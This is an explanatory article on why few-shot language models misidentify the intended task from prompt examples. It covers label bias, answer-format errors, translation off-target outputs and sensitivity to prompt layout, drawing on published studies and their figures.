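# Why few-shot language models sometimes fail to infer the intended task from their examples

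## How examples in a prompt specify a task, and four ways the answer can be wrong

A large language model is a program that reads a text and predicts what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until its predictions are good. After that the weights stay fixed, and the usual way to get the model to do a particular job is to put the job into the text it reads, the prompt. In-context learning means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A prompt for it can be very short:

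```
Review: The plot never gets going.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I laughed all the way home.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the two finished reviews is a demonstration, an input together with its answer. The unfinished review at the end is the query, the input the model must answer. In a classification task like this one, the answers are called labels, and the set of possible labels, here "positive" and "negative", is the label space. Nothing in the prompt states the task, so the model has to infer it from the pattern. If it does, it writes "negative".

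The method became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI built in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many as the prompt had room for, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Newer models accept far longer prompts, which makes room for many-shot prompting, with hundreds of demonstrations or more.

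GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. For a base model, the prompt above is the start of a document, and a label is one of several plausible continuations. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests, so a user can tell it to label each review positive or negative. It also tends to answer in full sentences where one word would do. A reasoning model reasons at length in writing before it answers, and can try to work out what the demonstrations have in common as it does so. Many of the classic experiments on few-shot prompting used base models from 2020 to 2023, so their results may not hold for the models people use now.

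### Four errors behind one score

If a model gets the third review wrong, the benchmark counts one error. At least four different faults could have caused it, and the benchmark does not distinguish between them.

The model may be doing a different task, such as answering "boredom" to name the emotion in a review when it was meant to sort good reviews from bad. This is a task-recognition failure if it happens because the model has not identified the intended task. The best sign of one is a run of wrong answers that would all be correct for some other question, such as "boredom", "joy" and "anger", each fitting its review. Wrong answers without such a pattern are much weaker evidence.

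The model may also do the right task but answer in a form that the marking program rejects, such as "The reviewer hated it". GPT-3 had a similar problem on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues point out that the passage doesn't show that the answer must end the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to other sensible continuations. Fill-in-the-blank demonstrations raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, although a single demonstration lowered it to 72.5%. The form of the answer is probably at fault if a human reader accepts answers that the program rejected, or if accuracy jumps once the prompt lists the permitted answers.

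With a lean toward one label, both the task and the form are fine. The model takes the review into account, but "positive" starts with such an advantage that it wins most of the time. To find a lean, an experimenter can split the accuracy by label and then try an input with no content, such as a blank review. If "positive" still wins easily, the preference has nothing to do with the film. Calibration means correcting the model's label probabilities for a preference of this kind. Brown and colleagues used a simple version on three multiple-choice datasets, scoring each answer by

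P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

so that an answer gained nothing from being a likely string of words in general.

Finally, a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the ability to do the task. GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes included slips such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the right calculation. After 100 demonstrations of words spelled backwards, GPT-3 restored only 0.44% of new ones. With the same written instruction and the same number of demonstrations, it restored 67.2% of words that had stray symbols between their letters. Misunderstanding the task does not easily explain that difference. GPT-3 processes words as chunks of several letters, which it would have to split to reverse a word. Errors caused by lack of ability should persist despite a clear instruction, more demonstrations and a list of permitted answers, and they should be more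 common on hard items than on easy ones.

These faults can occur together, and one remedy can fix two of them. The instruction "Answer positive or negative" specifies both the task and the form of the answer. If accuracy rises after adding it, the increase alone does not show which of the two the model had wrong.

### Scoring the permitted labels, or reading what the model wrote

The result depends heavily on how the experimenter collects the answer. In restricted scoring, the experimenter looks up the probability that the model assigns to each permitted label and takes the most probable one, without having the model write anything. Brown and colleagues usually handled two-way classification this way, giving the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False", and comparing their likelihoods. The method takes little compute and always yields a usable answer, but that answer can hide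 the model's failure to infer the task.

Suppose that for the third review the model gives "boredom" a probability of 0.60, "awful" 0.25, "negative" 0.04 and "positive" 0.02. Restricted scoring compares only 0.04 with 0.02 and records a correct answer. If those two numbers were swapped, it would record an error that looks like a misjudgment of the review. In both cases, the record hides the fact that the model put most of its probability on an answer to a different task or a word outside the label space. Those two faults can still lower accuracy, but an analyst will tend to mistake them for a label lean or a lack of ability.

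Open decoding lets the model generate any text and scores the result. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used it on a test where the only valid answers were X and Y. In one condition, the instruction didn't name the category that separated X from Y, so guessing between them would have scored about 50%. Several base models scored below 50% because they often wrote something else, such as Z. Restricted scoring would have put the same models close to 50% and hidden these invalid answers.

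Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, turned this into a measurement. They ran four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, first without demonstrations and then with five, and sorted every written answer into one of three bins. An answer could fall outside the label space ("neutral" in a two-way sentiment test). It could be inside the space but in a form the marking program missed ("none-entailment" for "non-entailment"). Or it could be valid. They then split the gain from demonstrations into a part that came from rescuing invalid answers and a part they called discrimination:

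(wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / all items

where both counts cover only items whose answers were valid before and after.

Demonstrations helped every model on every task by turning invalid answers into valid ones. Their effect on discrimination was erratic, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model, because demonstrations made about as many valid answers wrong as they corrected. A detailed instruction that listed the labels helped about as much as the demonstrations. So for these models, which date from about 2023, much of the apparent learning from examples came from fixing the form of the answer. However, Long and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random, and discrimination improved considerably when they chose examples similar to the query.

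Even with open decoding, every answer looks valid if the wrong task uses the same labels as the right one. The experimenter then needs queries on which the two tasks give different answers.

### GPT-3 on Word-in-Context

The Word-in-Context test has this difficulty. The model must determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the sample item that Brown and colleagues print, an outfitter supplies a safari in one sentence, and a man buys boots from a specialist outfitter in the other. The official answer is "no", though many careful readers would say the meaning is the same.

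Given 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-Large, a far smaller model trained on the task, scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well.

Any of the four faults could produce that score. GPT-3 may have been judging whether the two sentences were about the same subject, which would match the official labels about half the time. If it would otherwise have written something other than the two permitted words, scoring only those words would have forced a nearly arbitrary choice between them. The correct answer is "no" for half the pairs, so a model that always answers "no" also gets 50%. A model that cannot compare word senses at all will guess, and will also get about half the answers right.

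Brown and colleagues thought lack of ability was the likelier explanation. GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other, and they suggested that a model which only reads from left to right may be bad at looking back to compare. That is a reasonable guess, but the score is not a test of it. The paper's full results also list a zero-shot accuracy of 0.00 on Word-in-Context, which the paper does not explain. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the zero looks more like a problem with how the answers were formatted or scored.

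Later work has distinguished these possibilities in other models. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on two new versions of the task, one with clearly distinct senses and one with fine dictionary distinctions. On the version with distinct senses, average accuracy was 74.9% overall, 94.0% on pairs with different meanings and 55.8% on pairs with the same meaning. The models answered "False" 69.1% of the time, although it was correct for only half the pairs.

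That may partly be a bias toward one label. Lack of ability explains less of it, since the same models chose the right sense of a word in a single sentence 92.7% of the time when they had a list of senses and wrote out their reasoning. With the same two aids, accuracy on same-meaning pairs rose from 55.8% to 73.8%, a larger rise than one would expect if the models merely preferred the word "False".

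Zhou and colleagues also had people reread answers that the dataset counted as errors. On the fine-grained version, the annotators sided with the model in 76 of 140 cases and found that it had mistaken a word's sense in only 19. In a typical disagreement, over the word "club", a model might separate a social club from a decision-making body while the dataset counted both as an organized group. In such cases the model draws a stricter distinction than the dataset's makers intended, and the prompt doesn't specify how strict to be. On the version with distinct senses, mistaken senses accounted for 54 of 120 sampled errors, so ability still matters there. Most of the sampled answers had a single annotator, and these results don't establish what GPT-3 was doing in 2020. But they are a reason not to assume by default that a low score on this test means the model cannot compare word senses.

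### Inferring the task from the examples

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes a task it already learned in training. They thought this could vary by task, since GPT-3 must have learned translation in training but seemed more likely to learn word unscrambling from the prompt.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities their current names. In task learning, the model learns a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not already have. In task recognition, it identifies which known task the demonstrations point to. Pan and colleagues define recognition narrowly, as whatever the model can get from the inputs and the labels without knowing which label goes with which input. That fits the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random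 labels often reduce accuracy only slightly. In a broader sense, recognition also covers cases where the pairing of inputs with labels helps the model identify a known task.

The best-known theory of recognition comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Ordinary documents have a hidden common thread. A short biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model in training has to infer the thread from the sentences so far. The same skill then works on a prompt: after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". If the thread is a task, Bayes' rule gives

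P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

The first factor on the right, the prior, is how likely the task was before any examples. The second, the likelihood, is how well the task accounts for the examples. The model's prediction is an average over all candidate tasks, each weighted by the product of its prior and likelihood.

Suppose a prompt lists countries with cities, and only two tasks are in play: "capital city" with a prior of 0.7 and "largest city" with 0.3. The first example is France → Paris. Paris is both, so the likelihoods are equal and the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The next example is Australia → Canberra, with a likelihood of 0.95 under "capital city" and 0.05 under "largest city" (a little above zero, to allow for mistakes). Then

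capital city: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665
largest city: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015

and "capital city" now has a probability of 0.665 / 0.680, or about 0.98. One example did all the work. Japan → Tokyo and Egypt → Cairo would have added nothing, and neither would fifty more like them. It matters much more whether an example separates the candidate tasks than how many examples there are.

Now suppose the user wanted the largest city and happened to give France, Japan and Egypt, all with correct answers. Asked about Brazil, a perfect Bayesian reasoner would still answer Brasília instead of São Paulo, because the prior favors capitals and the examples fit both tasks equally well. A task-recognition failure can therefore occur without any bad inference by the model, when the prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify the task. The prior also makes some tasks need stronger evidence than others. With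 the same likelihoods reversed, one informative example such as United States → New York raises the probability of "largest city" to only about 0.89.

The numbers here are made up, and nobody can extract the real ones from a model. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the hidden variable as implicit and outside the experimenter's control. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training builds a reusable shortcut whose outputs approximate what Bayes' rule would give. The model does not work through the rule over an explicit list of tasks.

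Xie and colleagues proved, for an idealized model, that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible one for the intended task, on one main condition. For every rival task,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(intended ‖ rival) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

The left side adds up, word by word, the evidence an average example provides for the intended task over the rival. The right side is the noise from joining unrelated examples, since ordinary biographies do not follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". If every example is like France → Paris, the left side is about zero and the condition fails, however long the prompt. The proof also assumes that the intended task was among those in the training data. In experiments with small models trained on artificial text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but prompts that used concepts absent from the training text failed.

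There are good reasons not to take the theory too literally. Multiplying likelihoods gives the same product in any order, yet when Xie and colleagues reordered the same four examples, their own small model's accuracy changed by 10 to 40 percentage points. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Prompts whose examples all have the same label raise a separate objection. Pan and colleagues summarize a rival family of theories that treat in-context learning as closer to a small training run inside the model, in which the correct pairing of inputs and labels matters more.

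How Bayesian a model looks may also depend on whether it reasons before answering. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat a written task description as a prior and calculate how many demonstrations it is worth. They use a numerical prediction problem in which the ideal answer is known. For an ideal reasoner that has seen no demonstrations, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 of them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to some other task, its value drops to 4.7. After 100 demonstrations, which help to show whether the description applies, its value rises to 83.5. Every language model made far less use of a precise description than the ideal reasoner would when it answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal when they reasoned first.

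## Translation prompts that produce something other than a translation

In a two-way classification test, a model that is doing the wrong task can still get half the answers right. In translation, the mistake is obvious even without an answer key, such as when a user wants a French sentence in English and the model writes more French.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) doubted that GPT-3 learns to translate from the examples in its prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, they argued that the examples mainly help it locate a task it learned in training. A few sentence pairs contain very little of the vocabulary and grammar of French, so the model must have learned the language already. OpenAI's results had made it look as though the examples taught the model to translate. From French to English, the version with 13 billion weights scored 22.4 with no examples and 38.3 with 64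 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

If so, a clearer prompt with no examples should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tried two, which they called "simple colon" and "master translator":

```
French: Le chat dort sur le canapé.
English:
```

```
A French phrase is provided: Le chat dort sur le canapé.
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
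```

They ran both prompts on OpenAI's French-to-English test and re-ran OpenAI's own prompts. The BLEU scores below are for the model they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, re-run | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 32.9 | – | – |

On the larger model, both new prompts with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. This is decent evidence for Reynolds and McDonell's view, but it comes from one language pair, and the result was weaker on a smaller model. There, OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1, the master translator prompt 26.5 and the colon prompt 23.5. Reynolds and McDonell also could not run the prompt with 64 examples, and their re-runs on the larger model scored below OpenAI's published figures (24.1 instead of 31.4 with one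 example). It is therefore unclear whether the new prompts match GPT-3's best few-shot result.

When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 often didn't attempt a translation at all. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Both are sensible continuations for a base model, since "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence could easily begin a longer French passage. A line that begins with "English:" is much less likely to continue in French. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be similar if the cases where GPT-3 had not attempted a translation were excluded. They did not test this, but results from another model allow a partial check.

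### Examples that become part of the text

The colon prompt did worse with one example than with none, and ten examples only brought the score back to the level with no examples. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the single example as an earlier part of the same text. An example and a query can look like two lines of one story, and content from the example may then appear in the query's translation. Using many unrelated examples, or wording that presents them as separate exercises, makes it less plausible that the lines belong to one story.

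*Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023) reports a clear instance of an example's content leaking into the translation, but gives no counts. Bawden and Yvon tested BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion weights, trained on 46 languages. The French word "glace" can mean ice cream or mirror. After an example that used "glace" to mean ice cream, BLOOM translated a question about looking into a mirror as "or to an ice-cream to look at?" With an unrelated example, it correctly chose "mirror".

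The same sensitivity to an example's content can also help. BLOOM translated "They are very kind" with the feminine "elles" after an example that mentioned girls, and with the masculine pronoun after one about loans. In these tests the example was the previous line of the conversation, so BLOOM was right to use it as context, but nothing in the prompt's layout distinguishes such a line from an independent example.

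### Counting the wrong languages

Bawden and Yvon also measured how often BLOOM wrote in the wrong language. Their prompt had the form "English: [sentence] = Hindi:". They kept only the first translation in each output and ran a language detector on it. The table gives the number of outputs that the detector did not classify as the requested language.

| Direction | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 5 examples |
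|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi (2,507 sentences) | 509 (20.3%) | 76 (3.0%) | 104 (4.1%) | 50 (2.0%) |
| English to French (3,003) | 189 (6.3%) | 44 (1.5%) | 14 (0.5%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| Hindi to English (2,507) | 38 (1.5%) | 8 (0.3%) | 4 (0.2%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| French to English (3,003) | 49 (1.6%) | 24 (0.8%) | 15 (0.5%) | 16 (0.5%) |

Of the 509 failed zero-shot translations into Hindi, 476 were in English. With five examples, only 26 were in English. The detector labeled another 22 as Marathi or Nepali, which share a script with Hindi, so some of those may have been Hindi.

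Prompt wording mattered as much for BLOOM as it had for GPT-3. Given a question modeled on OpenAI's zero-shot format ("What is the Hindi translation of the sentence ...?"), BLOOM produced only 10 outputs in Hindi. About half its answers to the French version were not in French.

BLOOM's other common fault was continuing past the translation. For example, it translated a French sentence into English correctly, then added Spanish, German and Italian versions until it ran out of room. Bawden and Yvon scored the outputs before and after cutting off this extra text, which partly tests Reynolds and McDonell's prediction. From French to English, one example in the prompt raised the score from 15.5 to 34.6 on the full outputs, but only from 37.2 to 38.2 on the trimmed ones. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from stopping in the right place, which is a matter of answer form. For translation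 into Hindi, where BLOOM often used the wrong language, a larger share of the gain remained after trimming (12.1 to 15.7).

Another of their experiments suggests that the examples taught BLOOM little about the languages. They had it translate from Bengali to English with a single example and varied the example's languages. After trimming, the score was 29.9 with a Bengali-to-English example and 28.0 with a French-to-Arabic one, which contains no Bengali or English. Without a zero-shot score for comparison, these figures do not show how much either example helped, but any help from the French-to-Arabic example can only have come from showing that the task was translation and how to format the answer.

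### "I'm voting to close this question"

In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-2-13B, a base model from Meta, to translate into Russian an English sentence about plugging in an e-reader. The prompt stated the task, gave the sentence and ended with "Russian:". The model replied in English, "I'm voting to close this question as off-topic", on the grounds that it was not about programming. This is a stock comment from question-and-answer sites for programmers. Xu and colleagues call the reply a misinterpretation of the task, potentially linked to the model's training data.

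As remedies, they tried adding one or five examples, or writing the whole prompt in the target language with no examples. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English. The last column is for a version they trained further, first on ordinary text in all six languages and then on human translations.

| Into | No examples | Prompt in target language | 1 example | 5 examples | After further training |
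|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.59 | 22.66 | 22.32 | 23.26 | 28.96 |
| Czech | 0.87 | 20.80 | 20.77 | 20.89 | 32.38 |
| German | 13.69 | 25.91 | 25.71 | 26.32 | 31.47 |
| Chinese | 30.00 | 31.82 | 31.70 | 32.01 | 39.84 |
| Icelandic | 2.36 | 2.05 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 26.68 |

For Russian and Czech, this is strong evidence of failed task recognition. LLaMA-2-13B could clearly process some Russian, since it scored 36.50 when translating from Russian with no examples. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 16.00 into Russian on the same zero-shot test. A prompt in Russian fixed the problem as well as an example did, although it contained no translated sentence. Four more examples added less than one point.

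For Icelandic, however, neither remedy changed the score much; only further training did. The prompt may well have made the task clear, but the model could not write Icelandic well enough to do it.

### A preference for English

Including one example in the prompt does not always stop a model from answering in the wrong language. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) asked LLaMA-2 Chat, an instruction-tuned model, to translate English sentences into German. It very often answered in English. Adding an example improved the quality of the translations but did not prevent the English answers. The researchers also forced every answer to begin with the English words "Sure, here's the translation:", which may have made the problem worse.

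Their remedy was to run the model on two prompts at once, one asking for German and one asking for English, and to choose each next word by

p(word | request for German) − λ × p(word | request for English)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. As λ rose, the share of English answers generally fell, and the translations improved until λ passed 0.7.

This resembles calibration, since it subtracts a preference that the model shows whichever language the user requests. If the request for German had not affected the model's probabilities, the two terms would have been proportional and the subtraction could not have changed which word ranked first. So the request did have an effect, but a preference for English often outweighed it. Some wrong-language answers are therefore closer to label bias than to a failure to recognize the task.

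### Newer models and longer answers

More recent models can often infer the task from very little. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) gave six instruction-tuned models translation requests with spelling and grammar mistakes ("Tranzlate dhiss from ...") and no examples. They tested Czech to Ukrainian, English to German and English to Chinese, and left the language names and the sentence to be translated intact.

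Heavy misspelling lowered the share of answers in the requested language for every model and language pair. Its main effect, however, was to make the models add text by repeating the source sentence, paraphrasing the prompt or explaining their choice of words. The translations usually changed little. Even when a human could not read the instruction, the models frequently translated the sentence, though LLaMA-3.1 once treated the request as a cipher and tried to decode it. Two language names and a sentence were often enough to get a translation, much as in Reynolds and McDonell's colon prompt.

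Schmidtová and colleagues also warn that COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, does not penalize the wrong language. It can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user wanted Ukrainian. A direct count of output languages is safer, and the largest recent one comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*. They had 12 open models translate 66,000 sentences across 22 language pairs, again without examples. One prompt was the bare colon format, a second said to translate, and a third added that the model should output only the target text. These are the wrong-language rates for five of the models:

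| Model | Colon prompt | "Translate ..." | "Translate ... and only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.2% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 21.7% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| T5Gemma | 25.4% | 19.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 31.8% | 0.5% |

Gemma 3 looks worst at recognizing the task because it was translating and then adding commentary. The language detector can classify a correct Chinese translation as English if a long English explanation surrounds it. Qian and Scherrer counted explanations separately, and on the colon prompt, all of Gemma's wrong-language outputs also contained explanatory text. Telling Gemma to translate made no difference, but telling it to leave out everything else nearly eliminated these errors.

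Excluding every output with a detected explanation lowers the wrong-language rate on the colon prompt to below 2% for nine of the twelve models. The rate remains at 11.1% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 12.4% for T5Gemma, which are among the smaller models. Some of the remaining wrong-language outputs may be real failures to recognize the task. Qian and Scherrer found replies such as "I am an AI assistant", followed by an offer of help, instead of a translation.

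Examples are also good at removing surplus text. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), 66% of zero-shot outputs had unnecessary text around the translation, compared with 0.18% of outputs when the prompt included ten examples. Removing that text would raise a quality score even if the translations themselves were no better.

Stronger models can still misjudge which language the user expects when the prompt doesn't state it. *OLA* (2026) tested this with prompts that mix two languages. In one setting, Gemini 3 replied in the expected language 21.7% of the time, but 96.5% of the time once a written rule specified which to use, so its earlier failures weren't due to a lack of ability. The same kind of rule lowered Qwen 2.5's rate from 75.2% to 26.0%, and adding four examples had inconsistent effects across models.

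### Languages the model barely knows

Similar failures occurred in languages other than Icelandic. With one example, BLOOM scored 2.6 from English into Yoruba, a language with very little text in its training data, and Bawden and Yvon consider translations at that level meaningless. In the misspelling experiments, TowerInstruct, which does not officially support Czech or Ukrainian, often answered Czech-to-Ukrainian requests in the wrong language even when the prompt had no mistakes. Wrong-language output can therefore come from weak language support as well as from a misunderstood request, and the output alone may not show which.

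Recent models have the same weakness. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, estimated how well each model supports a language by the share of the model's vocabulary that appears when it processes text in that language. The share was low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, and translation quality dropped for language pairs that included them. The pattern was the same with five examples as with none. This is a correlation, and greater grammatical distance between two languages was also associated with worse translation.

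A model may work out the right word but fail to write it in the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) studied single-word translation with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's state into words. The middle layers sometimes held a correct answer in another language that the model then failed to convert into the target language. This is a failure to carry out the task, so a clearer prompt may do little to fix it.

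Conversely, examples can help even when the model already writes in the right language. *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) found no wrong-language output in English-to-Khmer translation, with or without examples. In the same experiments, examples raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's COMET score for Nepali by 3.8 points. The two results concern different languages, but they suggest that examples can also improve the wording of a translation when the model would translate without them.

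## The same examples in a different layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order the same and changed only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of answer options. For LLaMA-2-13B, the best and worst layouts of one task were 76 percentage points apart in accuracy. The prompts that Reynolds and McDonell wrote for GPT-3 differed from OpenAI's in wording, so the better ones may have stated the task more clearly, but that explanation is much less plausible when prompts differ only in layout, such as by a colon.

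### Generating equivalent layouts

Sclar and colleagues treated a layout as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Characters such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars join the fields. If the task has answer options, the layout also determines their labels (A, 1 or i) and what goes around each label, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

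For each of these parts, they listed values that people commonly use in prompts, and a program drew combinations at random. Two layouts counted as equivalent if they had the same fields in the same order and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. Extra rules excluded unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside the fields but none between them. The program applied the chosen layout to every example and the query. If the layout changed the options from A and B to I and II, the program also changed any instruction that told the model to answer A or B.

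Both layouts below are for a task where the model must classify a short passage by the kind of stereotype it involves: gender, profession, race or religion.

```
passage:<text>
 answer:<label>
```

```
passage <text>
 answer <label>
```

LLaMA-2-7B, given one example, scored 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. These figures come from restricted scoring, so the model could not lose points by writing something irrelevant. Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, and a model that merely hadn't worked out the task would be unlikely to do much worse. A model that almost always preferred one label could score far below 25% if that label was rarely correct. A preference for one label therefore seems the more natural explanation, though only a breakdown of the answers by label would show whether it is correct.

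Sclar and colleagues also used open decoding, where an answer was correct if the output began with the right label. This reversed the ranking of the two layouts, as the one with colons scored 61.2% and the one without them scored 33.2%. If both tests used the same model and number of examples, the colons are very unlikely to have hidden the task, since the model wrote the right label well over half the time when they were present.

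### Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning

The 76-point gap is an extreme case. In the main experiment, Sclar and colleagues tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

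The problem persisted when Sclar and colleagues moved from 7 billion weights to 70 billion, from one example to five, or from the base model Falcon-7B to its instruction-tuned version. In a wider search over 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 with one example. With five examples, the maximum was still 84.1. The instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but they tested it with open decoding because they did not have access to its full probabilities. None of these figures is directly comparable with the earlier 7.5 points, because trying more layouts turns up more extreme scores.

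The layouts that worked better for one model often didn't work better for another, which suggests that they weren't simply making the task clearer. A layout that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same layout was better in only 61% of pairs. Comparing models with a single layout is therefore risky. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least as much under a different one.

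Layout had a larger effect under open decoding. Changing a single element, such as a separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases, compared with 11% under restricted scoring. Median spreads ranged from 12 to 28 points across models. Invalid answers probably explain much of the difference. The correlation between accuracy and the share of outputs that began with any permitted label, right or wrong, was 0.64 to 0.76 for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for the Falcon models. Part of that correlation is automatic, because only a valid answer can be correct.

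Restricted scoring rules out invalid answers, so the remaining spread must have another cause. One possibility is that the layout changes the model's internal state just before it answers. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten layouts a prompt used, given a compressed version of that state from LLaMA-2-7B. It was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they analyzed, so a layout shifts the state in a recognizable way whatever the input is. Such a shift could easily favor the same label on every input, which would be a label lean.

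### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The models Sclar and colleagues tested are several generations old, but newer ones are sensitive to layout too. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied only the character that separates one example from the next. This considerably changed the scores of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Any of the models could rank first, depending on the character chosen.

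The broadest recent comparison comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Instead of accuracy, they measured how much a change of template alters the way a model combines the words of a question. They masked the words in every possible combination and recorded the model's confidence in the correct answer each time. From this they calculated what each group of words contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. If a group contributes I₁ under one template and I₂ under another, the change is

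|I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

which is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign.

One of their questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned the model's correct answer into a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly, from 0.624 to 0.608, a change of 0.03 on this scale. The joint contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, a change of 2, the maximum.

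The models' averages over all strong contributions ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Instruction-tuned models were generally more stable than base models, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series. Models that use all their weights for every word also did better than models that activate only some of them. Adding examples also helped, and the first example made the biggest difference for most models.

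Qin and colleagues suggest that a single example is enough to establish the task. But an example also shows that the answer should be a letter. Their measure depends on the probability of the correct letter, so the improvement could come from establishing either the task or the answer format. Their scale also does not translate into accuracy points. Between 60% and 80% of the strong contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

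Even when sensitivity to layout is lower, it can still be substantial. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that neither larger size nor instruction tuning reliably removes this sensitivity. For example, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an older instruction-tuned model, had a gap of 45.5 points between its best and worst prompts. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, found that the prompt format also affects how much the choice and order of examples matter, though less so in larger models. An experiment with one fixed set of examples may therefore overstate or understate the effect of layout for other sets.

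*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on the cause of these differences. It compares five ways of wrapping the same question, all meant to change only the form of the output, across four instruction-tuned models, seven tasks and 140,000 outputs. Differences in accuracy largely followed differences in how often a program could extract an answer from the output. This suggests that accuracy varied because of the form of the answers rather than because the models misunderstood the task, although the study tested question answering with instructions, not few-shot prompting.

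### Splitting the few-shot gain into three parts

Examples also teach the form of an answer, and Long and colleagues measured how much of their benefit comes from that. Besides discrimination, which counts only answers that are valid both with and without examples, their split has one part for answers outside the label space and one for answers in a form the marking program did not recognize:

label space = [(outside → correct) − (correct → outside)] / all items
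form = [(unrecognized → correct) − (correct → unrecognized)] / all items

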